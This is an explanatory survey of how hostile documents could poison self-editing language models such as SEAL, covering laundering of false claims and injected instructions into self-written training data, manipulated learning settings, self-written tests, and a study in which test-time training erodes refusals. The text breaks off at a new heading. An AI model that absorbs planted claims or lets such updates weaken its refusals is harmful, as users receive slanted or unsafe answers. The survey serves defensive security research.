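# Hostile documents and self-written training data in self-editing language models

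## How a self-editing model learns from a document

A self-editing language model changes its own weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, in response to what it reads. Someone gives the model a document, the model writes training text about it, and a training run on that text updates the weights. If the update works, the model can answer questions about the document without seeing it again. The training text, together with any training settings the model chooses, is called a self-edit. The best-known system of this kind is SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs), which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues presented in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* compares the process to a student writing study sheets from a lecture and then memorising them.

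A self-edit is meant to last, whereas the weights of most language models in use stay fixed after release. A fact that a user mentions to one of these models today is gone in the next conversation unless a separate memory feature brings it back.

The documents come from outside, and some may be hostile, meaning that someone has placed them where the model will read them in order to change what it later says or does. The model rewrites each document before its weights are updated, and this rewriting could help either the attacker or the defender. It might drop the hostile content (filtering), or it might keep the hostile effect but lose the signs by which a person or a scanner could have recognised it (laundering). As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on a SEAL-style model, so the evidence has to come from experiments on systems that are similar to SEAL in some respects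 and different in others. Judging how far those results apply to SEAL requires a fairly exact understanding of what it does with a document.

### Fine-tuning, LoRA and poisoning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), based on the tokens before it. Training means showing the model text and adjusting its weights slightly so that the tokens that really came next get a higher probability. Developers first do this on a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set, and it is usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when the set consists of example texts for the model to reproduce. Training works the same way on true and false sentences, so after enough SFT on "The bridge opened in 1932", a model will tend to produce "1932" after "The bridge opened in", whatever the real year was.

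LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap form of fine-tuning. A model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix $W$ frozen and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank $r$ is the width of the thin matrices, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 32 adjusts 256,000. SEAL needs an update this small because it trains, tests and throws away hundreds of slightly different copies of the model. The correction is small, but it acts on every input the model gets afterwards, including inputs unrelated to the document.

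Poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by controlling part of its training data. The simplest kind plants a false fact or a bias, such as favouring one company's products. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a certain word or condition, called the trigger, is present. For example, a coding assistant might write unsafe code only when a request contains one odd phrase. Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally for a tester who doesn't know the trigger. In the standard attack, the attacker writes the poisoned training examples directly, whereas a self-editing model writes most of the examples itself, based on the attacker's document.

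### SEAL's two loops

SEAL has an inner loop, which learns from one document, and an outer loop, which makes the model better at writing self-edits. Both work on pairs $(C, \tau)$. The context $C$ is the material to learn from, for instance an encyclopedia passage. The test $\tau$ is a way of measuring the result, for instance five questions about the passage with reference answers. One turn of the loops goes like this:

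1. The model, with weights $\theta$, gets $C$ in its prompt and writes a self-edit, $SE \sim LM_\theta(\cdot \mid C)$.
2. SFT on the self-edit produces an updated copy of the model, $\theta' = \text{SFT}(\theta, SE)$.
3. The updated copy answers the questions in $\tau$ without seeing $C$.
4. A grader marks the answers, and the mark becomes a reward $r$ for the self-edit.
5. The outer loop changes $\theta$ so that the model writes more self-edits like the ones that earned a reward.

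An invented passage might describe a town whose iron bridge opened in 1932, two years late, after a flood carried off the first piers. With SEAL's standard prompt, the model writes a list of implications "derived directly or indirectly from the content". The self-edit might contain the lines "A flood destroyed the bridge's first piers" and "The original plan was to open the bridge in 1930". The passage doesn't state the second line, which the model inferred from the opening date and the delay. Each line then becomes a small training document, and the test might include the question "What delayed the bridge?"

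Formally, the outer loop minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{RL}(\theta_t) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(C,\tau)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{SE\sim LM_{\theta_t}(\cdot\mid C)}\big[\,r(SE,\tau,\theta_t)\,\big]\Big]$$

which is the average reward, over documents and over the self-edits that the current model would write for them, with a minus sign because training minimises. The reward is binary:

$$r(SE,\tau,\theta_t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if training on } SE \text{ improves the model's result on } \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

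The reward depends on the current weights $\theta_t$ because the same notes can help one version of the model but not a later version that already knows the material. Rewards from an older version therefore become outdated, so SEAL always samples and tests self-edits with the current model.

There is a further difficulty, which is that the reward comes out of a whole training run followed by a quiz, and nobody can differentiate through that in any practical way. Zweiger and colleagues treat the reward as a constant. A self-edit with reward 0 then adds nothing to the gradient. If the model tries $n$ self-edits in all, and $K$ is the set of those that earned a 1, each paired with its document, the gradient is approximately

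$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(C,\,SE)\,\in\,K}\nabla_{\theta}\log LM_{\theta}(SE\mid C)$$

Apart from its scale, this is the gradient of SFT on the self-edits that helped. So the reinforcement learning amounts to having the model write several sets of notes, keeping the ones that raised the score, and fine-tuning the model to write notes like those. This procedure is called ReST-EM. The MIT group also tried GRPO and PPO, two more elaborate reinforcement learning methods, and found the training unstable.

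The reward is 1 when the updated model gives more answers that match the reference answers, which come from the passage. It doesn't depend on whether the passage is true or on what else the update did to the model, so a self-edit that teaches the answers along with a slant earns the same 1 as one without the slant. Training therefore gives the model no incentive to filter out hostile content when it writes self-edits, and some incentive not to, since leaving material out could make the updated model miss a question. According to VentureBeat's *Self-improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL*, a SEAL model could in principle learn to avoid training on malicious inputs, because the method works with any task that has a computable reward. Zweiger and colleagues did not build a reward for this.

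After the outer training ends, learning from a new document takes only the first two steps: the trained model writes a self-edit, and SFT applies it. The outer loop needs reference answers, which the MIT group lists as a limitation because most documents don't come with questions and answers. They suggest having the model write its own questions while the document is still in its context.

### The knowledge experiment

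The main test of SEAL uses SQuAD, a Stanford dataset of Wikipedia passages with questions, but withholds the passage when the model answers. The model is the base version (pretrained but not trained as an assistant) of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights. Zweiger and colleagues chose SQuAD because this model understands the passages when given them but can't reliably answer the questions without them. Any gain should therefore reflect what the update put into the weights.

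Each round of outer training used 50 passages, with five self-edits for each. Every self-edit went through the inner loop three times with different random seeds to reduce the effect of chance. A round therefore required 750 small fine-tuning runs, which took about six hours on two H100 processors. In this experiment, only the best of the five self-edits for each passage counted as a success, so each round ended with SFT on 50 examples. There were two rounds, so the entire difference between the trained writer and the untrained one comes from roughly a hundred successful self-edits.

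In the inner loop, the model trained on each line of a self-edit ten times, using LoRA at rank 32 and a fairly high learning rate of 0.001. The final test covered 200 other passages with 974 questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

| Training text | Who wrote the implications | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | – | 33.5% | 32.2% |
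| Passage and implications | Qwen2.5-7B, no outer training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications | GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | Qwen2.5-7B after two rounds | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the bare passage gained less than one point. This fits the starting point of Yang, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, that a model needs hundreds to thousands of differently worded versions of a fact before it learns the fact. In SEAL the rewriting supplies the variety, and nearly all the learning comes with it. That cuts both ways for security. A writer that drops a false claim leaves the model with little more than one wording of it, while a writer that keeps the claim hands the attacker several fresh wordings for free. (The measure here is recall of facts. A planted habit or a backdoor might need less repetition, or more.)

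The headline comparison with GPT-4.1 usually gets more weight than it deserves, because the gap between 47.0% and 46.3% is about seven questions out of 974, effectively a tie. The rise from 39.7% to 47.0% is more reliable, because both results use the same model, passages and prompt, and only the writer's training differs. In the example that Zweiger and colleagues print, the self-edit had become much longer and more detailed by the second round.

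In the run with 200 passages, the model wrote five self-edits per passage and then trained on all of them at once. The writer had trained only on single passages, but it kept its advantage over the untrained writer. How SEAL compares with GPT-4.1 is less clear. The figures in the table come from the first version of the paper, from June 2025. A much-expanded version followed in September, and SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)* (2025), a web summary from October, gives 58.2% for SEAL and 59.4% for GPT-4.1's text. A secondary source is weak evidence, but it is enough reason not to rely on the claim that SEAL beats GPT-4.1 in the larger run.

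The wording of the request turns out to matter about as much as the outer training. Zweiger and colleagues tried five prompts on single passages:

| Request to the model | No outer training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| Long list of implications | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| Very long list of implications | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
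| Rewrite the passage in a few different ways | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| Rewrite as questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% |

With the "rewrite" prompt, a model that has had no outer training scores higher than the version of SEAL behind the paper's headline result. The best version of SEAL in the paper is thus a paraphraser, so experiments on whether poison survives paraphrasing are quite directly relevant to it. They are less directly relevant to the "implications" prompt, which lets the model omit material or add its own conclusions.

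### Whether SEAL also trains on the original passage

If SEAL trains only on the self-edit, a hostile document can affect the weights only through what the model writes in that self-edit. If the passage is also included in the training data, SEAL trains on the attacker's exact words, however the model rewrites them.

The SEAL paper is inconsistent about whether the model trains on the passage itself. In the introduction, Zweiger and colleagues write that they fine-tune on synthetic data "rather than" directly on the passage. Their appendix agrees, describing a procedure that splits the generated text at line breaks and trains on the pieces. But their list of baselines includes one that trains on both the passage and the implications the model wrote, and they describe it as the same setup as SEAL without the reinforcement learning, which would mean that SEAL trains on the passage too.

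The released code supports the same conclusion. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong et al., 2026), which used SEAL as the base for its experiments, reports that the released implementation joins the model's text to the original passage before training, and calls this an explicit design choice. It seems safe to conclude that SEAL, as its makers built and measured it, trains on both the passage and the model's text.

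So even if the writer filtered perfectly, one intact copy of the attack would remain in the training data. The "passage only" row suggests that such a copy alone does little for the recall of facts. An operator could also leave the passage out. Experiments by Cheong and colleagues, which did this to measure the effect of the synthetic text alone, give some idea of how much accuracy would be lost. With the "implications" prompt, accuracy on the 200 test passages began at 20.3% and never exceeded 27.9% over four rounds of outer training, compared with 39.7% to 47.0% in the original. With the "rewrite" prompt, it began at 50.3% and fell round by round to 40.7%, whereas in the original it rose from 49.4% to 55.6%.

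Cheong and colleagues suspect that the passage had kept the model stable, and that without it, repeated training on self-written text causes drift. They may be right, but they also changed several other things. They used Qwen3-8B, which had already been through heavy reinforcement learning, and trained it with settings that suited the older Qwen. They kept two good self-edits per passage where SEAL kept one, and they used a different model as the grader. The most interesting result is the 50.3%, which is about what SEAL got from the same prompt with the passage included. This suggests that a close paraphrase makes the passage itself nearly redundant. An operator who used the "rewrite" prompt might then be able to drop the passage with little loss in performance, at least before any outer training.

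### The puzzle experiment

SEAL's second test uses coloured-grid puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and its self-edits contain no prose. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their outputs, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The method builds on test-time training, in which a model updates its weights on the inputs it receives while in use. Here, the model is briefly fine-tuned on the puzzle's examples and altered copies of them before it attempts an answer.

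People normally choose the alterations and the training settings by hand. In SEAL the model chooses. Its self-edit is a short block of settings:

- four yes-or-no switches for kinds of extra data (basic alterations such as rotations and flips, changes of grid size, chains of alterations, repeats)
- whether to train on all tokens or only on those of the output grid
- the learning rate
- the number of epochs, meaning passes over the data

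Zweiger and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, write 15 self-edits for each of 11 outer-training puzzles. They kept the self-edits that led to a correct answer within 375 training steps and fine-tuned the model once on those. The model then wrote 5 self-edits for each of 8 new puzzles.

Without any weight updates, the model solved none of the puzzles. With self-edits, 20% of attempts succeeded before the outer training and 72.5% after it. A configuration that people had tuned by hand, the "oracle", reached 100%. The sample is very small, since 72.5% is 29 of 40 attempts, over eight puzzles. The oracle's perfect score is also partly due to how the puzzles were chosen, because the researchers picked only ones that this small model could solve with good settings.

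In this version of SEAL, the model only chooses settings, and the training data are mechanical copies of the input examples. A corrupted example would go into training rotated and reflected, without any rewording that might remove the corruption. The model also sets the learning rate and the number of passes after it has read the input, and these affect how much damage the same bad text does.

### Other systems that write training text from documents

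SEAL uses one model as both writer (the model that produces the training text) and learner (the model that trains on it), but the method doesn't require this. Zweiger and colleagues mention a "teacher-student" variant, in which a separate teacher is rewarded for the student's improvement, and the GPT-4.1 row in the knowledge experiment already uses different models for the two roles. With a separate writer, an operator can have a stronger or more suspicious model read the documents. A separate writer also changes what the text can pass on, since its leanings may differ from the learner's.

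In the work of Yang and colleagues, one model normally writes the training text and another learns from it. To teach a model the contents of a small collection of specialist documents, they have GPT-4 write a large and varied body of text about the collection. Llama 3 8B, a smaller open model, then continues its pretraining on that text. No outer loop trains GPT-4 on whether its text helped, so nothing corrects what it leaves out or tones down.

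Cheong and colleagues gave a single model more control than it has in SEAL, where a person writes the prompt that determines what a self-edit looks like. In their version, Qwen3-8B writes that prompt and the training settings, then follows the prompt and learns from the result. One variant relied only on the model's weights to write the prompt. The other also used an archive of the best and worst prompts so far, which the researchers had seeded with SEAL's prompts.

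The variant with the archive settled on a mixture of its seeds (paraphrases in several formats, followed by implications), and its accuracy peaked at 45.1%. By the later rounds, the model without an archive was turning passages into metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes, under an instruction to encode the meaning "through transformation rather than direct replication". Its accuracy stayed between 26% and 29%. Such text shares few words with its source, so a scanner that looks for the document's phrases in the training data would find little. The text also seems to preserve few of the document's facts. Question-answering scores can't show whether a slant would survive this rewriting better than a date does.

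The same experiments show that a model can harm its own accuracy by choosing bad settings, even when no attacker is involved. The archive variant's first instruction on the test passages came with a learning rate of 0.0015 and 15 passes over the data, and accuracy after the updates was 4.4%. Cheong and colleagues attribute this result to the learning rate, which was too high.

Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, leave the writing alone and change what happens after it. Their complaint about methods like SEAL is that SFT stores facts without teaching the model to use them. They first fine-tune a model on some source documents, giving weights $\theta_S^{sft}$, and then train it further by reinforcement learning to use what it has just stored, giving $\theta_S^{rl}$. The difference between the two is a "skill vector", which they add to any model that has just had SFT on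 new documents:

$$\theta_{final} = \theta_T^{sft} + \lambda\,(\theta_S^{rl} - \theta_S^{sft}), \qquad \lambda = 1$$

This method reaches 56.9% on SQuAD with Qwen2.5-7B. Tang and colleagues compare that with SEAL's 47.0%, but SEAL got 55.6% with the "rewrite" prompt, so the lead is smaller than their comparison suggests. They generate the training text as SEAL's baselines do, using a model with no outer-loop training, so the gain doesn't come from better training text. Because the skill vector is finished before the new document arrives, a hostile document could corrupt $\theta_T^{sft}$, the part that holds the facts, but not the vector. In SEAL, by contrast, a hostile document in the outer loop could change how the model writes about every later document.

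### From the laboratory to use

Zweiger and colleagues presented SEAL at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Zweiger told MIT News that November that "fully deployed self-adapting models are still far off", and Jyothish Pari, the other lead researcher, told VentureBeat that updating weights while a model is in use would need new systems infrastructure. One obstacle is the 30 to 45 seconds it takes to test a single self-edit during the outer training. Another is forgetting, because the model gets gradually worse on earlier passages as edits accumulate.

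Both statements are a year old and concern full deployment. Trying the method requires much less than deploying it. The code is public under a licence that allows commercial use, the models in the experiments are free to download, and all the outer training for the knowledge experiment takes about half a day on two processors.

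## Where a hostile document can influence the self-edit

An attacker who uses a document against a self-editing model only has to get the model to read it. The model then writes the training data itself, so the attacker doesn't need access to its weights or training code.

It is unknown whether this would work on SEAL. A second round of searches in December 2026 found no published test of hostile documents on a SEAL-style model. One may exist, because *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, cites a work on auditing "self-editing language models" that the searches did not find. Researchers have published attacks on systems that store what they learn as readable text or code. In *EVOMAL* (2026), coding agents that read a planted skill (a reusable piece of code) later wrote malicious skills of their own, and the harm continued after the planted one was removed.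 In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) used a single hostile episode to make a self-updating defence learn such a broad rule that it refused legitimate requests. SEAL stores what it learns in its weights, so any argument about whether an attack would work on it has to start from its design.

### The attacker and the goal

The attacker might be someone who writes a web page, a supplier who sends a product manual, a user who uploads a file, or anyone who edits a public reference work. Stoner (2026), in *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain*, describes adding an invented championship to Wikipedia and says the edit has stood since early 2025. He expects models to absorb it when developers next train on a copy of the site. A self-editing model could absorb the false claim as soon as it read the page.

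*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by the channel they control. Some can only type into the user interface, some can plant content in documents that the system retrieves, and some can corrupt a model or its data before release. Lin and colleagues argue that self-updating systems blur these differences, because one planted text that reaches the weights can do lasting damage that normally requires tampering before release. For weight updates, they argue from how the systems are designed, since their case studies cover two agent frameworks.

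Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) report in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can rehearse the attack on it. This assumption is plausible for SEAL, because the code and the models are public. The attacker can't predict the exact training text, because the model samples its self-edits at random, but they could run the same document through their own copy many times to see what it usually writes. This rehearsal is less reliable if the operator uses a private prompt or does their own outer training.

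The attacker may want any of several things:

- a false belief, such as a wrong fact about a product
- a slanted preference, so that the model recommends the product to people who never mentioned it
- weaker refusals, so that the model goes along with requests it used to turn down
- a trigger that brings out some planted behaviour
- degraded quality, so that the model gets worse at everything

SEAL is designed to move claims from documents into a model's weights, so a hostile document can plant a false belief through the normal process. Planting a trigger is harder, because the self-edit has to preserve both the trigger and the behaviour that goes with it. SEAL's main experiment would have been a poor test for weaker refusals, because it used a base model, which has had no assistant training to teach it to refuse.

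Fendley and colleagues judge an attack's success by how often the planted behaviour appears, but also by performance on ordinary inputs, persistence through later training, and stealth. With a self-editing model, the attack could be visible in the document or in the self-edit. An obviously hostile document might still produce an innocent-looking self-edit, and a reviewer who checks only the self-edit would then miss the attack.

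How far an attack spreads depends on what the operator does with the updated weights. Cheong and colleagues discard each updated copy after its test, but they also train the writer on the best self-edits, so an attack could persist in the writer. If a deployed system keeps a separate LoRA correction for each user, a hostile document harms only the user whose model read it, but if the system adds every correction to one shared model, the document harms every user. An operator who stores a LoRA correction separately can delete it and get the original weights back exactly, so Lin and colleagues' claim that weight changes cannot be precisely rolled back is too strong for LoRA. Rollback becomes difficult when a single correction combines the effects of many documents, as in SEAL's run with 200 passages, or when the altered model has already written self-edits about later documents.

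A hostile document could influence five things in SEAL. The published experiments leave some of these routes more open than others:

| What the document influences | Step of SEAL | Open in the published experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| The claims in the self-edit | Writing | Yes |
| The writer's behaviour, through an instruction | Writing | Partly, as the main model had no assistant training |
| The tone or persona of the self-edit | Writing | Yes |
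| The learning rate and number of passes | Weight update | Only with puzzles |
| The test questions and reference answers | Test and reward | Only through the people who wrote them |

### A false claim about a kettle

Imagine a passage about an invented kettle, the Tarn. It gives the kettle's capacity and launch year correctly, then adds, falsely, that the Tarn needs half as much electricity as other kettles to boil the same water. Asked for implications, the model might write:

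- The Tarn halves the electricity needed to boil water.
- A household that switches to a Tarn will have a smaller electricity bill.
- Most kettles waste at least half of the electricity they use.

All three lines follow from the passage. The last is a false claim about kettles in general, which the attacker didn't write and may not have thought of. The model trains on each line ten times. Weeks later, when a user who has never heard of the Tarn asks which kettle would save electricity, the attacker's false fact has biased the model toward recommending the Tarn.

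A false claim can first be caught when the model writes the self-edit. An ordinary electric kettle already puts most of its electricity into the water, so no kettle could halve the amount needed, and a capable model might have learned enough physics to detect the error. But SEAL prompts the model only to write what follows from the passage, not to check whether the passage is true. Even with such a check, the model could only catch claims that conflict with something it has learned, so it would miss a false claim that the Tarn kettle had won a consumer test.

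A cautious writer might keep the claim and add a warning that it comes from the manufacturer, but SEAL's processing of the text could easily lose that warning. In the single-passage experiment, each line becomes a separate training document, so a warning on one line isn't attached to the claim on the next. When GPT-4.1 is the writer, Zweiger and colleagues also drop the first line if the second begins with "1.", because the first is usually filler such as "Sure, here is the list". A warning placed above a numbered list would therefore be dropped too. In the run with many passages, the self-edit stays whole.

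The operator could also check the self-edit before training on it, a step that SEAL's algorithm doesn't include. Checking it against trusted sources would work better than having a program search it for the document's own phrases. The search would probably find the line about halving electricity, but not the one about other kettles wasting it.

Training may also fail to teach the model the claim. SEAL's main result amounts to a net gain on about one in five of the questions that the unmodified model got wrong, or about one in three with the best prompt. The model can't already know anything about an invented kettle, so these fractions indicate the attacker's chances better than the headline accuracy does. But they are averages over ordinary facts, and an attacker can make a claim more prominent than an ordinary fact.

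Even a claim the model learns from a hostile document may fade, since SEAL gradually forgets earlier passages as edits accumulate. An operator can't rely on this forgetting as a defence, because it also removes true claims.

### Instructions and tone

A document can also contain instructions meant for the model that reads it. A model trained to follow instructions may obey them, which is known as prompt injection. SEAL's prompt puts the passage between the labels "Passage:" and "Implications:", and nothing else marks which words come from outside. In an ordinary chatbot the effect usually ends with the conversation, but SEAL turns the model's output into training data. Lin and colleagues describe this as a change from a passing injection to one encoded in the weights.

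If the kettle passage included a request to praise the Tarn, the self-edit might contain a dozen favourable sentences and no trace of the request. This is a clear case of laundering, since a scanner that looks for commands in the self-written training data would find only statements. If SEAL also trains on the raw passage, the model would still see the request, but training on a request mostly makes a model more likely to write similar requests, rather than to carry them out.

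An instruction could also make the model writing the self-edit leave something out. This would be useful to someone who controls only part of the document, such as a comment underneath a critical review, though pointless for someone who wrote all of it. Fendley and colleagues note that almost all published poisoning attacks insert or replace text, and that few delete it. Omissions are hard to notice in a self-edit because any list of implications leaves things out.

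The base model in SEAL's main experiment would tend to continue the patterns in a passage, and it might ignore a command that an assistant would obey. The Qwen3-8B model that Cheong and colleagues used is closer to what an operator would deploy, so SEAL's own model probably understates this risk. Sentences added to the self-edit only because of an injected request often don't follow from the rest of the passage, and a second model could flag them by comparing the self-edit with the passage. That comparison would not catch the false claim about electricity, because the claim does follow from the passage.

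A document's tone can carry over into the self-edit even if the document contains no false sentences or instructions. If the kettle passage reads like an advertisement, the notes may too, and the model is then trained on each line of them ten times. The "rewrite" prompt probably preserves tone better than the "implications" prompt, which tends to reduce a passage to plain statements. If so, the "rewrite" prompt, which gives SEAL its best accuracy, is also the most exposed to this problem.

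Even a small amount of text might change how a model behaves elsewhere. Schneier (2026), in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, quotes researchers who found that narrow fine-tuning can have broad and unpredictable effects, including backdoors. In one experiment, a model trained only on benevolent goals adopted malevolent ones when the prompt gave a particular year. The researchers add that filtering out suspicious data may not prevent such effects. However, they chose their training data to produce the effect, and an attacker who supplies one document has much less control over what the model trains on.

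### Training settings

For the experiments with passages, Zweiger and colleagues fixed SEAL's learning rate and number of training iterations in advance, so a document couldn't affect them. MIT News describes SEAL as a model that can choose these settings itself, but that is true only of the puzzle experiment.

In the system that Cheong and colleagues built, the model chooses its own settings, but it does so before it sees any passage, and at test time one set of choices applies to all 200 passages. A hostile passage therefore cannot influence those settings. An operator could copy this order of steps with little effort.

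Where a document can influence the training settings, it blurs the distinction that Fendley and colleagues draw between data poisoning, in which the attacker changes only the training data, and model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the training procedure. An attacker whose document leads the model to raise its learning rate has done some of both. The damage can be severe. In one of Cheong and colleagues' tests, a badly chosen learning rate cut accuracy to 4.4%. But such damage would be easy to notice because the model would fail ordinary questions, so influencing the settings is mainly useful to an attacker who wants to degrade the model. An attacker with a subtler goal would need an increase large enough to make the model learn the planted text but small enough to preserve its other abilities. Fixed upper limits on the learning rate and the number of training passes would prevent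 most of these attacks.

### Tests that the model writes itself

Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could draft its own test questions for documents that come without any. The same document would then be the source of both the training data and the questions used to test the model.

Suppose the model writes five questions about the kettle passage, and the reference answer to one of them, about electricity use, is the false claim. A self-edit that repeats the claim can help the updated model match all five reference answers. A self-edit that leaves it out will probably lead to four matches at best. How much the lower score matters depends on the reward. If any improvement earns a reward of 1, a self-edit that filters out the claim could still succeed. If only the best of five self-edits counts, as in the knowledge experiment, it would tend to lose to one that keeps everything.

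A knowledgeable grader wouldn't help under SEAL's current rules. Zweiger and colleagues instruct GPT-4.1 to mark answers only against the reference answer, without outside knowledge, so it would have to accept the claim about the kettle even if it could tell the claim was false. People who write questions from a false passage may also write false reference answers, but at least one of them might notice the error. If the model writes its own test after obeying an instruction in the passage, it could also obey one about which questions to ask.

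One document has a limited effect on the writer because it supplies only one of the 50 examples in a round of outer training. An attacker with many documents could do more. Self-written tests could also cause trouble after outer training if an operator used them to decide which updates to keep, because absorbing the false claim would make an update pass.

Some evidence suggests that corrupting both the training text and the score is worse than corrupting either one alone. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) attacked a standard sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Poisoning only the SFT data failed, as did poisoning only the reward model (a separate model that scores answers), but poisoning both succeeded. SEAL has no reward model, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but the access an attacker needs seems relevant. The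 attacker in that paper has to reach two stages of training, whereas with self-written tests a single document would reach both the text and the score.

Telling a model to check its own work for planted content may not remove that content. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) reports a test with preferences planted in conversation. Telling the model to verify that its answer didn't adopt any injected preference left GPT-4o-mini's contamination rate at 75% and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 70% to 80%. The rise may be partly chance, because the interval around the GPT-4o-mini figure runs from 66% to 82%. Both models are also old. The proposed explanation, that a model judging itself from a contaminated context has nothing clean to compare with, also applies to self-written tests. Questions on the same subject from an independent source would provide a clean comparison.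 For the kettle, they might come from a physics textbook.

### Whether rewriting strengthens or filters the attack

SEAL's design suggests two conclusions about rewriting. Both are inferences, and neither has a direct test behind it.

Rewriting may make an attack stronger. In SEAL's main experiment, nearly all the learning came with the implications the model wrote, and almost none with the raw passage. If the same holds for false claims, an attacker's sentence would have little effect by itself, and the model would learn the claim mostly from its own restatements.

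Some of that gain may come from the amount of training rather than the new wording. SEAL's inner loop trains on one document at a time, so a self-edit of twenty lines produces 200 weight updates over ten passes, while a passage used as a single document produces ten. If repetition matters most, an attacker could write a repetitive document and would need less help from the writer. The kind of rewriting also matters. When Cheong and colleagues left out the passage, their model learned far more with the "rewrite" prompt than with the "implications" prompt, so the inference is much stronger for close paraphrase than for rewriting in general.

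*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found that common poisoning attacks mostly fail to spread from one model to another through synthetic training data. This does not show that a hostile document would fail to influence SEAL's self-edits. In the attacks studied, the poison is in the first model's weights and has to surface in answers to unrelated requests, whereas in SEAL the hostile document is in the prompt and the model is asked to write about it.

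The other inference is that rewriting can't be a complete filter if the model also trains on the raw passage, as SEAL apparently does. The logic is hard to dispute, but its practical importance is less certain because the two inferences are in tension. If the model learns almost nothing from a raw passage, leaving it in the training data does little harm.

For false facts, the raw passage is therefore probably less dangerous than what the writer does with the claim. This may not hold for a trigger or a tone, which might need less repetition than a fact. Even for facts, the model learned little from the passage when it was the only training text, but it might learn more when the passage appears alongside twenty accurate sentences about the same kettle. SEAL's existing question set could help settle this without any hostile documents. Someone would need to find the questions whose answers are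 missing from the self-edit, then compare how often a model trained on both the passage and the self-edit answers them correctly with how often a model trained on the self-edit alone does.

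## What happens when a model trains on hostile text without rewriting it

Judging whether rewriting strengthens or weakens an attack requires knowing what the attack does without it. Two studies from 2026 provide that baseline for one possible goal of an attacker, weakening the model's refusals. In both, a model updates its weights on the attacker's original text while in use.

### Updates that last for one answer

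In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) studied a model that trains for a few steps, answers a request, and then returns to its original weights. They tried three kinds of training text, each with its own loss, the quantity that training lowers.

With the prompt alone, the model trains on the harmful request $x$ that it is about to answer:

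$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prompt}} = -\log p_\theta(x)$$

The attacker adds nothing to the request, and the training only makes its wording more predictable to the model.

With supplied examples, the attacker provides five other harmful requests $x^{(i)}$, each followed by the opening words $y^{(i)}$ of an answer that agrees to help:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{examples}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{5}\log p_\theta\big(x^{(i)}, y^{(i)}\big)$$

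The openings are only 10 to 20 tokens long and stop before any harmful detail.

With a supplied opening, the attacker writes the first words $y$ of a compliant answer to the request itself. The model trains on those words, given the request:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{opening}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This setting is a simpler stand-in for test-time reinforcement learning.

The main test used 50 harmful requests and seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. After 1, 2, 5 or 10 training steps, each model answered each request ten times. The measure, ASR@10, is the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in the ten tries. It is a strict standard: a model that gave a harmful answer one time in ten, at random, would score about 65%. The averages with LoRA were:

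| Training text | No training | Five steps | Best number of steps for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 4% | 7% | 17% |
| Supplied examples | 4% | 95% | 95% |
| Supplied opening | 4% | 89% | 93% |

Antonelli and colleagues emphasise the last column. For the prompt alone, that column overstates the attack's effect, because it takes the highest of four results for each model, and some of those peaks are probably noise. When every model trains for the same number of steps, the average never exceeds 13%. The effect also varied widely between models. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 2% to as much as 38%, but Llama 3 70B never exceeded 8%, and Qwen3 32B never exceeded its initial 2%. The two largest models ran with settings adapted from smaller ones, so better tuning might have done more damage. Still, training on a clean prompt erodes safety in some small models, and there is little evidence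 that it does so in large ones.

The attacks with supplied text don't have this weakness. They also worked through Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service, where ten steps on supplied examples brought the 120-billion-weight GPT-OSS to 100%. Training on the prompt alone produced no harmful answers on Tinker.

Reading the examples was much less harmful than training on them. When the models saw the same five examples as earlier turns of the conversation, without a weight update, average ASR@10 was 10.9%. After five training steps on them, it was 94.9%. In most configurations, a single example was enough to do serious damage.

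The gap between the prompt and the examples suggests a risk for self-editing models. A bare request contains no answer, so it gives the model little to imitate, while the examples demonstrate agreement. In one of the prompts they tried with SEAL, Zweiger and colleagues ask the model to rewrite a passage as questions and answers. If the passage is hostile and the model complies, it could turn fairly weak training text into something like the supplied examples. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a model trained as an assistant might refuse to write the answers.

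### Broken answers that look harmful

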